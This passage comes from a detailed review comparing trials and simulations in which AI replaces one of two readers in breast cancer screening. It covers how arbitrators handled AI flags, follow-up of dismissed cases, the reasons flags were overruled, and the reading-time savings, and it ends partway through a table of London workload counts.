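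Counting cancers per flag avoids most of the problem, because the number of flags does not depend on whom the arbitrators recalled. The 1,886 flags raised only by the AI led to 19 detected cancers, and the 1,858 raised only by a single radiologist led to 9, so the AI's rate was about twice as high. With so few cancers, however, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.6. The measure also probably understates the AI's performance, because the arbitrators dismissed more of the women flagged only by the AI, and cancers among dismissed women are not counted.

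The comparison between women flagged by two radiologists and women flagged by one radiologist and the AI is more persuasive. In both groups, two of the three readers had flagged the mammogram. The arbitrators recalled 57.2% of the first group and 38.6% of the second, but found about seven times as many cancers per flagged mammogram in the second. Of the women they recalled, 2.5% had cancer in the first group and 25% in the second. Stricter arbitration explains very little of this difference. If the arbitrators had recalled only 38.6% of the first group and still found the same number of cancers, the 2.5% would have risen to just 3.7%. They seem to have given too much weight to agreement between radiologists, too little to agreement with the AI, or both.

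Even so, this does not show that the arbitrators should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Matching the 14.2% recall rate for single radiologists would have meant recalling about 180 more. The 22% predictive value is an average for the women they did recall, who presumably had the most suspicious mammograms. The next 180 might have included several cancers or none.

Results from GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation of AI as an extra reader, suggest that most cases flagged only by AI look harmless even to readers trying to be lenient. Senior readers recalled 4.1% of the women whose cases they reviewed and found cancer in 20% of the women recalled, which is very close to the Stockholm result. In an earlier study described by Lehnen (2026), using AI as an extra reader found 7% more cancers than double reading. In Stockholm, adding AI to two radiologists raised detection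 by 8%.

The trial team also accepts that arbitrators may recall fewer of these women because the signs of cancer are less obvious, not because they distrust the AI. In the French reader study described earlier, Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers had dismissed 13 correct AI flags on cancers. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. But small cancers are not always early, and one of the Stockholm women whom only the AI had flagged had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node.

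In Stockholm, two radiologists had already passed every case that only the AI flagged. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing this "nudged" the arbitrators towards dismissing the flag. This caution is reasonable because two independent all-clears make cancer less likely. But in a service that has replaced one reader with AI, only one person would have passed the mammogram, and arbitrators should give a single all-clear less weight. The 4.6% recall rate may therefore be lower than it would be in such a service.

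### The follow-up that has not appeared

In the later analysis, arbitrators dismissed flags raised only by the AI for almost 1,800 women and flags raised by only one radiologist for about 1,600. None of these women had further tests, so the trial could not tell which of them had cancer. Comparing how many in each group later developed it would show whether the arbitrators had applied too strict a standard to the AI.

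Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up, a period that ended in May 2024 for the last women screened. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Large-scale Breast Cancer Screening (ScreenTrustCAD)*, a copy of the trial's official registration, still lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting. Results for the dismissed women do not appear to have been published.

Stockholm's interval cancer data may not settle the matter when they become available. In the Norwegian data, about 4 in every 1,000 women dismissed at arbitration developed an interval cancer. At that rate, Stockholm would have about 7 interval cancers in the AI group and 6 in the radiologist group. Even if the AI group had about 14, chance could explain the difference. It would help to include cancers found at the next screening round and to check whether each tumour appeared where the AI had marked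 the image, because a cancer elsewhere in the breast would not mean that the flag had been right.

Longer follow-up may also show that some AI flags first counted as false alarms were early signs of cancer, a possibility raised by a Dutch study reported in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). But follow-up cannot show whether replacing one reader with AI leads to fewer interval cancers than ordinary double reading. Every woman in ScreenTrustCAD had the same three readings and the same chance of arbitration, so there is no separate group to compare.

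### How the London study worked

Warren and colleagues used old mammograms so that they didn't have to wait for follow-up. They selected 50,000 women from two London centres, most of them screened in 2016, and had 39 months of follow-up for each. The local records contained fewer interval cancers than national data indicated, so they added cases from other years to make up the shortfall. They then excluded 4,354 women whose mammograms the software could not process and 44 with incomplete or conflicting records, which left 45,602.

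The study compared two versions of double reading for the same women. The human arm used the first and second readers' original opinions. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. The researchers applied each centre's own rule for choosing which cases to arbitrate, which produced 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Pairs of readers from a group of 22 then decided all 8,732 arbitrations.

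Arbitrating the human arm again was a useful precaution because readers may behave differently when no patient is waiting for the result. If the researchers had compared new decisions about AI flags with the centres' original decisions, any difference might have come from the study setting. Both arms were mixed together in batches of ten in the same sessions, so the setting should affect them more equally.

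Each pair looked at the current mammogram, and at the one from the previous screening round if there was one, before seeing the earlier opinions. In the human arm, they then saw transcribed notes and diagrams from both readers. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and a copy of the images with boxes around the areas the AI had marked as suspicious. Unlike the Stockholm arbitrators, the London pairs did not see a score, so they could not tell a high-scoring AI flag from a borderline one.

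For 954 women, the human reader's notes included an opinion but not the location of the suspicious area. Leaving these women out did not change the main results.

### Cancers before and after arbitration

By the end of follow-up, 723 of the women had been diagnosed with cancer. The table shows how many of them at least one reader in each arm had flagged, and how many would have been recalled after arbitration. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Warren and colleagues report.

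| Type of cancer | Women | Human arm, flagged | Human arm, recalled | AI arm, flagged | AI arm, recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 352 | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
| Interval | 136 | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| All | 723 | 403 (55.7%) | 347 (48.0%) | 473 (65.4%) | 356 (49.2%) |

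Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the human arm, but after arbitration it led by only 9. Nearly all of the lost advantage was in interval and next-round cancers, which the original screening had not found. The AI arm flagged 124 women with these later cancers and the human arm flagged 51, but the arbitrators' decisions left only 31 women in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm to be recalled.

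In the AI arm, the arbitrators were therefore also less likely to recall women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Among such women who were flagged, about 41% in the human arm were recalled after arbitration, compared with 25% in the AI arm. The pattern was the same at both centres, although their arbitration rules differed.

Arbitration had the opposite effect on false alarms, where the AI arm started out worse. Before arbitration, specificity was 88.2% in the AI arm and 91.3% in the human arm. Afterwards, it was 96.8% and 96.5%. Arbitrators spared roughly 3,900 women without cancer from recall in the AI arm, compared with about 2,300 in the human arm.

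### Wrong and right decisions to overrule the AI

The arbitrators wrongly overruled the AI for 93 women with cancer: 13 with screen-detected cancers, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. They also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, or about 25 for every time they overruled it wrongly.

Accepting all of these flags would have been a poor alternative, adding 2,400 recalls and raising the recall rate from 3.9% to 9.2%. Only about 1 in 26 of the additional women would have been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with 1 in 5 of the women the AI arm did recall. Many women would have gone through tests and worry for each cancer that the service might have found sooner.

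When the AI flagged a woman whose cancer would be found only later, the arbitrators were no more likely to recall her than a flagged woman without cancer. They overruled 80 of the AI's roughly 105 flags for interval or next-round cancers (76%) and 74% of its false alarms. By contrast, they overruled only about 4% of its flags for screen-detected cancers.

Some of these 80 decisions were less mistaken than the count suggests. The AI flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, but it marked the right place in only 16% and 15%. In almost half of the flagged women who later had cancer, the AI had therefore marked a different area. An arbitrator who examined that area and found it harmless may have judged the image correctly.

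Kelly and colleagues found similar results with this software across five NHS services. Before arbitration, it flagged a quarter of interval cancers and a quarter of next-round cancers. It located the precise tumour in 58.1% of the flagged interval cancers and 53.1% of the flagged next-round cancers.

If about half of the 80 overruled flags were in the right place, the arbitrators missed a chance to find perhaps 40 cancers earlier. That is nearly 1 for every 1,000 women screened, close to the gain in GEMINI. The London figure is an upper estimate because the study counted any recall of a woman with a later cancer as a success. In a real clinic, tests on some of these women would have found nothing, and some of the next-round cancers may not yet have existed.

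### Non-inferior, but not clearly earlier

Warren and colleagues set out to show that substitution would not lower sensitivity or specificity by more than 5 percentage points. Sensitivity was 1.2 points higher in the AI arm (95% confidence interval: 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher), and specificity was 0.3 points higher. Substitution was therefore non-inferior on both measures.

The margin was generous, since a 5-point drop in sensitivity would mean missing cancer in 36 more of the 723 women who had it. The lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 5 more. This is good evidence that replacing the second reader with AI does not cause many more missed cancers when experienced arbitrators work in pairs.

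Of the 356 cancers that the AI arm recalled, 325 were screen-detected, meaning the original screening had also found them. To diagnose cancers earlier, the AI arm had to recall more women with interval or next-round cancers. It recalled 31, compared with 21 in the human arm.

Warren and colleagues conclude that substitution did not lead to earlier detection. That is slightly stronger than the figures justify, because 10 extra women out of 45,602 could be chance or a small real gain. A gain of that size would mean about one earlier diagnosis for every 4,600 women screened, and only a far larger study could confirm it. The results do show that the AI's much larger lead before arbitration did not carry through to recall.

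The clearest improvement was a drop in false alarms at the first centre, which arbitrates disagreements. Its recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, and its specificity rose from 96.4% to 97.0%. At the second centre, which arbitrates every flag, neither measure changed by more than 0.1 percentage points. This difference fits the arbitration rules, because replacing a reader with AI gave arbitrators a chance to clear women whom two human readers would have recalled without arbitration, and this could happen only at the first centre.

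The London readers may have been more or less willing to recall a woman than they would be at work, because nobody's care depended on their decisions. Arbitrating both arms together reduces this problem but may not remove it. For example, if readers take an unfamiliar AI less seriously when nothing is at stake, the AI arm's results would suffer more. All but one of the readers were also new to using AI, and their decisions might change after a few months of seeing its flags every day.

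The two studies partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Arbitrators in Stockholm decided which women were recalled, but nobody has reported what happened to the women they dismissed. The London study has that follow-up, although its arbitrators' decisions did not affect anyone's care. They also worked in the situation that substitution would create, in which only one human reader has cleared a mammogram that the AI flagged. They still overruled most of the AI's flags, so the second reader's all-clear in Stockholm is unlikely to be the only reason arbitrators there recalled so few women.

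### What simulations assume about arbitrators

Most studies of replacing one reader with AI include no new arbitration, so researchers need a rule to settle the disagreements that the AI creates. Sharma and colleagues used one such rule, and the table shows how it applies to a service that arbitrates only disagreements.

| First reader | AI | Original second reader | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
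| No flag | Flag | No flag | No recall, because the second reader saw nothing |
| No flag | Flag | Flag | The original arbitration decision |
| Flag | No flag | Flag | Recall, because the second reader agreed |
| Flag | No flag | No flag | The original arbitration decision |

The first row contains the cases of most interest, those that only the AI flagged. The simulation dismisses all of them, including any cancers, so it cannot show the AI finding a cancer that both human readers missed, even if the AI's mark would have made it obvious to an arbitrator. In the third row, the simulation recalls every woman, although real arbitrators would clear some of them.

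The cases in these two rows are common. In Sharma and colleagues' simulation, the two original readers had agreed with each other in nearly three quarters or more of the cases where AI and the human reader disagreed. The simulated recall and detection rates depend heavily on how the rule settles these cases.

Even when an old arbitration decision exists, the arbitrator made it after seeing a colleague's flag, perhaps with a note or a diagram, whereas a new arbitrator would see the AI's flag. The Stockholm results suggest that this difference matters, since arbitrators there recalled women flagged by a single radiologist about three times as often as women flagged only by the AI.

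In a Danish simulation, Elhakim and colleagues instead assumed that arbitrators would be as accurate when AI and a human reader disagreed as when two human readers did. This assumption allows the AI to find additional cancers, but it may overestimate how many. In the AI arm of the London study, arbitrators recalled 31 of the 124 flagged women with later cancers, whereas they would have recalled about 51 at the human arm's rate.

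Studies of AI reading alone can give an even more optimistic impression. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tested AI on 306,839 mammograms from three English centres, and the AI flagged 152 of 379 interval cancers. If arbitrators overruled those flags at the same rate as the London pairs did, fewer than 40 of the 152 women would be recalled. The software and the centres were different, so the real number could be higher or lower.

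A service could better estimate recalls and cancers by having its own arbitrators judge a sample of the new disagreements from a past screening round, including cases where the woman later developed cancer. The London study needed 8,732 arbitrations to compare two whole workflows, but a few hundred would show roughly how often a service's arbitrators overrule the AI.

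## Why arbitrators overrule correct AI flags or accept wrong ones

The best-supported reasons for overruling the AI are misplaced marks and comparison with earlier mammograms. The London arbitrators overruled the AI for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, but in many of these cases the AI had marked harmless tissue and missed the tumour. Because cancer is rare, arbitrators are probably stricter with all flags. There is less evidence that they dismiss correct flags simply because a machine raised them.

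### Marks in the wrong place

Experts who took no part in the London arbitrations had drawn a box around each cancer, or around the place where it later appeared. Warren and colleagues compared these boxes with the AI's marks for 84 of the 93 women. They had no location for the other nine.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
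| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only other areas | 36 |

Even in the last group, the woman lost a chance of earlier diagnosis when the flag was dismissed, because tests on the wrong area might have found the cancer by luck. That is more likely if the mark is in the correct breast. Across five NHS services, Kelly and colleagues found that the same software marked the correct breast for 88.0% of the interval cancers it flagged, although its mark was often not on the tumour itself.

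Other products also misplace marks. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers after screening with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. The AI had marked the cancer in 16 cases and somewhere else in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, whose mammograms can be harder to interpret. Ten of their interval cancers had an intermediate or high AI score, but the AI had marked the wrong place in seven of them.

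In Stockholm, the AI marked the right place in all 19 cancers that it alone flagged, according to Dembrower and colleagues. However, the arbitrators had agreed to investigate these cancers, and a well-placed mark makes them more likely to investigate. The result does not show how accurate the marks were on the flags that the arbitrators dismissed.

An arbitrator may see nothing suspicious even when the AI has marked the right spot. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms for 119 Swiss interval cancers and, even in hindsight, saw no abnormality in 82 (69%). In the tomosynthesis study, the equivalent share was 41%. An arbitrator who sees only normal tissue inside the box would have only the AI's flag as a reason to recall the woman.

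The clearest mistakes must therefore be among the cases of the 48 London women whose cancer the AI had marked, though probably not all 48 were clear mistakes. The 13 screen-detected cancers are the most likely ones, because the original service had seen enough on those mammograms to recall the women. The experts who located the cancers also graded how visible each one was, and applying those grades to the overruled cases would help separate poor decisions from reasonable ones.

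### Too many marks

False marks may distract arbitrators from a correct one. Women with cancer whose AI flags were overruled had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. But this comparison exaggerates the role of distraction, because the overall average includes women the AI never flagged, who had no marks. The overruled group also includes the 36 women whose only marks were false, so arbitrators had no correct mark to be distracted from.

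Distraction also cannot explain why arbitrators dismissed the 24 cancers that had no other marks. It is plausible mainly for the 20 women with both correct and false marks, and perhaps for some of the four with two or more cancers. The AI marks each of the four images separately, so one harmless area seen from two angles can count as two false marks.

The arbitrators were somewhat or very dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations involving AI. So they seldom dismissed a flag they considered reasonable. The ratings don't show what they disliked about the AI's assessments, and people who have just rejected an opinion are likely to rate it poorly.

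### Earlier mammograms

Arbitrators can check whether a suspicious area has changed since the last screen, while the software in London and Scotland examined only the current images. Of the 93 women whose cancers the London arbitrators dismissed, 75.3% had earlier images available, compared with 50.5% of all AI-arm arbitrations. Where earlier images were available, the arbitrators said they had changed the decision in 65.7% of the dismissed cancers and 60.0% of all cases. (The paper's discussion gives slightly different percentages.)

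On these figures, earlier images influenced about 46 of the 93 decisions, which makes them a major factor. But the difference in how often they were available may partly reflect which women the AI flags. Kelly and colleagues' figures imply that women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images, account for about 30% of first readers' flags but only 15% of the AI's. A group made up entirely of AI flags will therefore tend to include a higher proportion of women with earlier images.

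The Scottish evaluation recorded the reasons for dismissing flags at the time. The senior readers rejected just over half of 1,290 flags because they saw no notable change from earlier images. Comparing images is sound practice, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the follow-up data to show how many of these roughly 690 women had such a cancer.

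### A colleague's all-clear

In Stockholm, two readers had cleared the mammogram, which may have nudged arbitrators towards dismissing AI flags. This explanation is weaker in London, where only one reader had cleared the mammogram and arbitrators had a chance to form their own view before seeing that reader's opinion.

The Stockholm results also suggest that arbitrators did not greatly overrate a colleague's all-clear. Among the women they recalled, 22% had cancer if only the AI had flagged the mammogram and 25% if one radiologist had flagged it too. If arbitrators had been much too strict with the first group, the few women they recalled from it should have been clearly more likely to have cancer than those recalled from the second. But these are averages, so they cannot show how many cancers the arbitrators would have found by recalling a few more women. Showing arbitrators the same AI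 flag with and without a colleague's all-clear would be a better test.

### The rarity of cancer

Of the 8,732 London arbitrations, 8,148 involved women without cancer. A typical batch of ten cases therefore contained one cancer or none. This low rate affects how strong the evidence on the image needs to be before recall makes sense.

Suppose a service considers recall worthwhile if a woman has at least a 10% chance of cancer, or odds of 1 to 9. The odds after looking at the image are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that appearance is in women with cancer than in women without it. In the London arbitrations, the odds beforehand were about 1 to 14, so recall would require a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. In Stockholm, arbitrators found 19 cancers among 1,886 flags raised only by the AI, or odds of about 1 to 98. If they missed few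 other cancers among those flags, recall would require a likelihood ratio of about 11.

Arbitrators can reasonably hold AI flags to a high standard when few turn out to be cancer, but they make a mistake if they get so used to false alarms that they dismiss signs strong enough to justify recall.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows that readers' standards can shift considerably when cancer is common. Three Swedish radiologists double-read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and settled flagged cases in consensus discussions. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with the AI's scores and marks. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer.

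| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening service, after consensus | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI, after consensus | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI, after consensus | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, before any consensus | 69% | 96% |

The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall patients. But the original readers had earlier images and information about symptoms, which the study radiologists lacked, and were making decisions that affected real patients. Those differences probably explain some of the fall in specificity from 98% to 67%. The fall still fits the theory, and arbitrators who see almost no cancers should become less willing to recall patients.

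At the London centre that arbitrated every flag, pairs of arbitrators recalled 14 of the 29 women with interval or next-round cancers whom the human arm had flagged, but only 15 of the 63 whom the AI arm had flagged. The rarity of cancer does not explain this difference, because about 8% of the arbitrated women in each arm had cancer and the pairs read both arms in the same batches. The arbitrators may have noticed that flags raised by the AI alone were less often right, or the cancers that only the AI flagged may have been harder to see.

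### Knowing that a machine raised the flag

The French experiment by Sossavi and colleagues separated the effect of being told whether the first reader was AI or a radiologist from the effect of that reader's marks. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned either AI or one of five radiologists as the first reader, and separately randomised whether they told the second reader which it was. All the marks appeared as the same kind of box. They also set the AI's operating point so that its sensitivity matched the human first readers'.

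When AI read first, second readers corrected its mistakes in 19.1% of readings if they knew the first reader was AI and 13.6% if they did not. These percentages correspond to 84 and 60 corrections, each out of 440 readings of a single breast. Most of the corrections removed false alarms. Knowing about the AI therefore made second readers more sceptical, and this mostly helped.

The second readers dismissed 13 correct AI flags, 7 when they knew the source and 6 when they did not. With numbers this small, knowing the source could still have some effect, but it was clearly not the main cause. The second readers dismissed none of the human first readers' correct flags, although there must have been about as many of those, roughly 158 from each source. Something about the AI's marks, or the tumours it found, made its flags easier to reject even when readers did not know the source. Sossavi and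 colleagues suggest the cause may be subtle tumours, too many false alarms, or boxes that were too large or too small.

The experiment differed from arbitration in several ways. Over a third of the women had cancer, the readers had no earlier images, and a single second reader made the final decision. The readers had also received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors before starting, so they may sometimes have guessed which boxes came from AI.

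### Low trust and missing reasons

The title of Grimm's (2025) editorial on the Stockholm trial, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, blames mistrust. The London readers did report low trust. In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 who responded "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. One did not trust it at all, four trusted it moderately and one very much.

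Eighteen of the 21 readers gave at least one of two specific reasons for this caution. Twelve called the AI unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (calcium deposits, which are often harmless), and 12 because of its results in women with earlier images; six gave both reasons. The software in the French experiment was different but had a similar weakness, with calcifications making up 45% of its false marks. Comparing each reader's trust with how often they overruled correct flags would show whether low trust caused mistakes. Without that comparison, the low trust may simply reflect the many false alarms the readers had seen.

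The London software also gave no reason for its marks. It put a box around an area without labelling it as a mass, calcifications or something else. Kelly and colleagues point out that the national screening software requires a reason for each recall, which the AI cannot supply. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may sometimes be unable to see why the AI flagged a woman for recall.

In Scotland, the senior readers gave "no lesions seen" as the reason for only 2.4% of the AI flags they dismissed. They could usually see something in the marked area and judged it harmless. An explanation that only named the feature would have added little in those cases, though it might help with subtler ones.

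### Following the AI when it is wrong

The London arbitrators accepted 817 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. The AI did not necessarily persuade them, because the first reader had also flagged some of these women and some harmless areas look like cancer to anyone. In the French experiment, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on harmless masses. They had no earlier images, which might have shown that a mass had been there unchanged for years.

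People can also give too much weight to the absence of an AI flag. In the Swedish study of cancer prevalence, seeing the AI's result led readers to withdraw 168 flags and add 6. Of the withdrawn flags, 57 were for women who had cancer. Readers changed their minds more often when the signs were subtle, such as distorted tissue, and rarely when they had been fairly sure of cancer.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In one, readers move towards the AI's overall balance between missed cancers and false alarms, which may be useful if the service has chosen that balance well. In the other, readers rely too heavily on the AI and make more mistakes of every kind. The Swedish readers clearly moved towards the AI's balance, but as a result they also failed to recall some women who should have been recalled.

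In substitution, the same risk arises when the first reader flags a mammogram and the AI does not. The London figures imply that arbitrators overruled the first reader's flag for 24 women with cancer, 11 of whom had screen-detected cancers. The arbitrators might have overruled some of these flags whatever the AI had found, so 24 is an upper limit on the harm from trusting the AI's all-clear.

### Possible remedies

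Letting the software compare current and earlier mammograms would address the most common reason for dismissing its flags in Scotland and a frequent complaint in London. Both research teams recommend this, but neither tested it. If it reduced false flags, the remaining flags should also become more credible.

A service can reduce false flags immediately by raising the AI's threshold for flagging. When de Vries and colleagues simulated a less sensitive setting for the extra reader, the number of flags to review fell from 1,345 to 896, and the AI still found 10 of the 11 additional cancers. The simulation did not test whether reviewers would take the remaining flags more seriously if they saw fewer false alarms.

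*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes an AI "safety net" in Germany that prompted radiologists to reconsider mammograms they had judged normal but the AI had rated highly suspicious. It showed an alert for only 2,233 of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, nearly half, and 204 women turned out to have cancer. That is about 9 cancers per 100 alerts, compared with 1 per 100 flags raised only by the AI in Stockholm. The comparison is loose, because the German radiologists were reconsidering their own first opinion, and a second reader might have found some of the same cancers.

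Showing a score for each mark could help arbitrators distinguish a strong flag from a borderline one. The Stockholm arbitrators, unlike the London pairs, could see such scores but still dismissed more than 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised, so scores do not remove the problem. Nobody arbitrated the same cases without scores, so it is unknown whether the scores helped arbitrators choose the right flags to accept. A score could also mislead arbitrators if they read it as the chance of cancer, which Kelly and colleagues found their software did not estimate accurately.

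Warren and colleagues also propose better explanations, including the type of abnormality. Outside mammography, Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, found that the form of an explanation affects both physicians' accuracy and their trust in the AI. A service should measure accuracy and trust separately, because an explanation that increases arbitrators' trust could also lead them to accept more false alarms.

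Warren and colleagues also suggested feedback on which women turned out to have cancer, but did not test it. A service could train arbitrators on old mammograms with known outcomes instead of waiting years for new results. The training cases should include both correct and misplaced AI marks, so that arbitrators do not learn to accept every flag on a woman who later had cancer.

Hiding the source of a flag looks less promising. In the French experiment, it led to 24 fewer corrections and only one fewer dismissal of a correct flag. It would also stop arbitrators from using what they know about the software's weaknesses, such as its tendency to flag harmless calcifications.

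AI could instead advise arbitrators on areas that people have already found suspicious. Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, tested this on the records of 2,257 women recalled by a German screening unit. The software scored each suspicious area, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if the unit had ignored every area without a displayed score. Ignoring those areas would have avoided 592 of 1,969 false-positive recalls (30.1%) but missed 17 of 295 cancerous areas, each in a different woman. One of these women had another cancer that the software detected, so 16 would have lost their diagnosis, one for every 37 false-positive recalls avoided.

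The software missed a larger share of cancerous areas among women recalled for calcifications (10 of 154) than among those recalled for masses (2 of 135). It also failed to mark about a quarter of all the cancerous areas automatically, although it gave most of these a score when a reader clicked on them. An arbitrator would therefore need to find these unmarked areas first to get the software's score for them.

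Kerschke and colleagues included only women who had been recalled, so their method could cancel recalls but could not reverse arbitrators' dismissal of a correct AI flag. The method also applied a fixed rule, whereas real arbitrators would weigh the AI score against what they saw. The Swedish radiologists had AI information during their consensus discussions. They found 16 cancers they had missed without AI, but missed 39 they had previously found.

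## Whose working hours are saved and whose are added

When AI replaces one of two readers, a screening service has almost half as many routine readings to do but more arbitrations. Arbitrations take longer than readings, and in some services only radiologists do them. Most studies of this design put the overall saving at about a third of reading time, but even with that saving, work can shift from radiographers to radiologists.

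### Reading time per woman

A read-equivalent is the time one person takes for a routine reading of one mammogram. With two human readers, the time per woman screened is

2 + *k* × *a*

where *a* is the arbitration rate and *k* is the number of read-equivalents one arbitration takes, adding up the time of everyone involved. With AI as one of the readers, it is

1 + *x* + *k* × *b*

where *b* is the arbitration rate with AI and *x* is the share of women whose mammograms the AI cannot process, who still need a second human reading. The service saves 1 − *x* − *k*(*b* − *a*) read-equivalents per woman. It breaks even when *k* equals (1 − *x*)/(*b* − *a*).

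At the first London centre in the study by Warren and colleagues, the arbitration rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, adding 5.5 arbitrations per 100 women. If the AI could process every mammogram, the break-even *k* would be 1/0.055, or about 18, meaning that an arbitration would have to take as long as about 18 routine readings to cancel the saving. Mammograms that the AI cannot process hardly affect this figure, because they neither save reading time nor add arbitrations.

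### How long an arbitration takes

Both AIMS papers assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading (*k* = 5). Kelly and colleagues base this on averages of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a single reading, from a 2005 British study of an older kind of computer-aided detection. That study used the mammograms of 6,111 women, according to Ridley in *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection*. The main assumption behind the AIMS time savings therefore relies on timings that are about 20 years old.

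Kelly and colleagues treat the 132 seconds as the total staff time. If it were the length of a meeting between two people, *k* would be nearer 11, and the first London centre would save about 17% of its reading time instead of 33%. The difference could affect most English centres, because most of those that Cooper and colleagues studied arbitrated in groups.

More recent timings from Scotland suggest a lower *k*. De Vries and colleagues report that routine readings at the GEMINI centre average 30 to 60 seconds, and arbitrations by a third reader average 60 to 120 seconds. The midpoints give a *k* of 2 for a single arbitrator, or 4 if two people each spend that long.

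The extra reviews that AI prompted in GEMINI were even quicker. A member of the study team timed them with a stopwatch, and 63% took no more than 30 seconds. The average was about 32 seconds, estimated from the midpoint of each time band, though two or three people took part in each review. Reviewers recalled under 1% of the women whose cases took up to 30 seconds and 31% of those whose cases took more than two minutes. If most AI flags are this easy to dismiss, the arbitrations that AI adds may take less time than those a service already holds. But the GEMINI reviewers knew that the ordinary process had already cleared each woman, which probably made them faster.

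A person reading alone also takes longer on suspicious images. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that in a Norwegian trial, the median reading time was 25 seconds for normal digital mammograms and 88 seconds for those on which a reader correctly flagged a cancer. On this evidence, *k* could reasonably range from 2 for a lone arbitrator to 10 for a slow panel.

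The table shows the formula's results for several studies of substitution, assuming the AI can process every mammogram. One is an Australian simulation by Marinovich and colleagues, with results reported in the review by Sossavi and colleagues.

| Source | Extra arbitrations per 100 women | Break-even *k* | Saving if *k* = 2 | Saving if *k* = 5 | Saving if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | 1.6 | 64 | 45% | 39% | 31% |
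| Warren and colleagues, second London centre | 2.5 | 40 | 43% | 34% | 24% |
| Warren and colleagues, first London centre | 5.5 | 18 | 43% | 33% | 19% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 9.0 | 11 | 40% | 25% | 4% |
| Marinovich and colleagues, Australia | 15 | 7 | 33% | 11% | −20% |

Replacing one reader with AI saves at least a third of reading time in every study if arbitrations are quick. If they are slow, the result depends on how many arbitrations the AI adds. In the Australian simulation, the AI added 15 arbitrations per 100 women, but only 5 at a less sensitive operating point. With *k* at 5, that change alone would raise the saving from 11% to about a third.

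The same review concludes that replacing a second reader may simply move effort to arbitration. That conclusion fits the Australian study fairly well but is too pessimistic for most of these studies. The review also lists a 21% fall in arbitration for ScreenTrustCAD, but the trial's own counts show a 21% rise, from 4,104 to 4,972.

### What the published savings count

Studies report their savings in different units, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

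| Source | Published saving | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 44.2% | Readings, with a consensus meeting counted as about two |
| Capital Region of Denmark | 33.5% | Apparently routine readings only |
| Sharma and colleagues | 30.0% to 44.8% | Readings and arbitrations, with *k* at 4 for the low figure and 1 for the high one |
| de Vries and colleagues, main workflow | 19% to 31% | Examinations read, with each extra review counted once per reviewer |
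| Warren and colleagues | 36% and 44% | Reading time, with *k* at 5 |
| Kelly and colleagues | 32.1% | Reading time, with *k* at 5, including mammograms the AI could not process |

MASAI's 44% saving in readings would change little if consensus meetings were weighted differently, because triage left the number of meetings almost the same. Counting each meeting as five readings instead of two lowers the saving to about 42%.

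In Copenhagen, about two thirds of mammograms had one reader instead of two, which removed about a third of routine readings. This matches the published 33.5% without counting consensus discussions.

The range that Sharma and colleagues give comes from applying two values of *k* to the same counts, not from statistical uncertainty or variation between hospitals. With *k* at 5, as in AIMS, the saving would be 25%. The range also differed by centre. It was 24.0% to 43.2% at Leeds and 38.2% to 46.9% in Hungary, where AI added fewer arbitrations.

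The range of savings in GEMINI depends on how many people review the extra cases that AI flags. Each additional reviewer lowers the saving by about 6 percentage points, because the AI sent 12.4% of women for extra review and double reading takes about two readings per woman. This calculation counts a 20-second review as a full reading, so it may understate the time saved.

### Recomputing the London savings

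The savings of 36% and 44% that Warren and colleagues report for the two London centres do not follow directly from the published counts.

| Measure | First centre, two readers | First centre, with AI | Second centre, two readers | Second centre, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine readings | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
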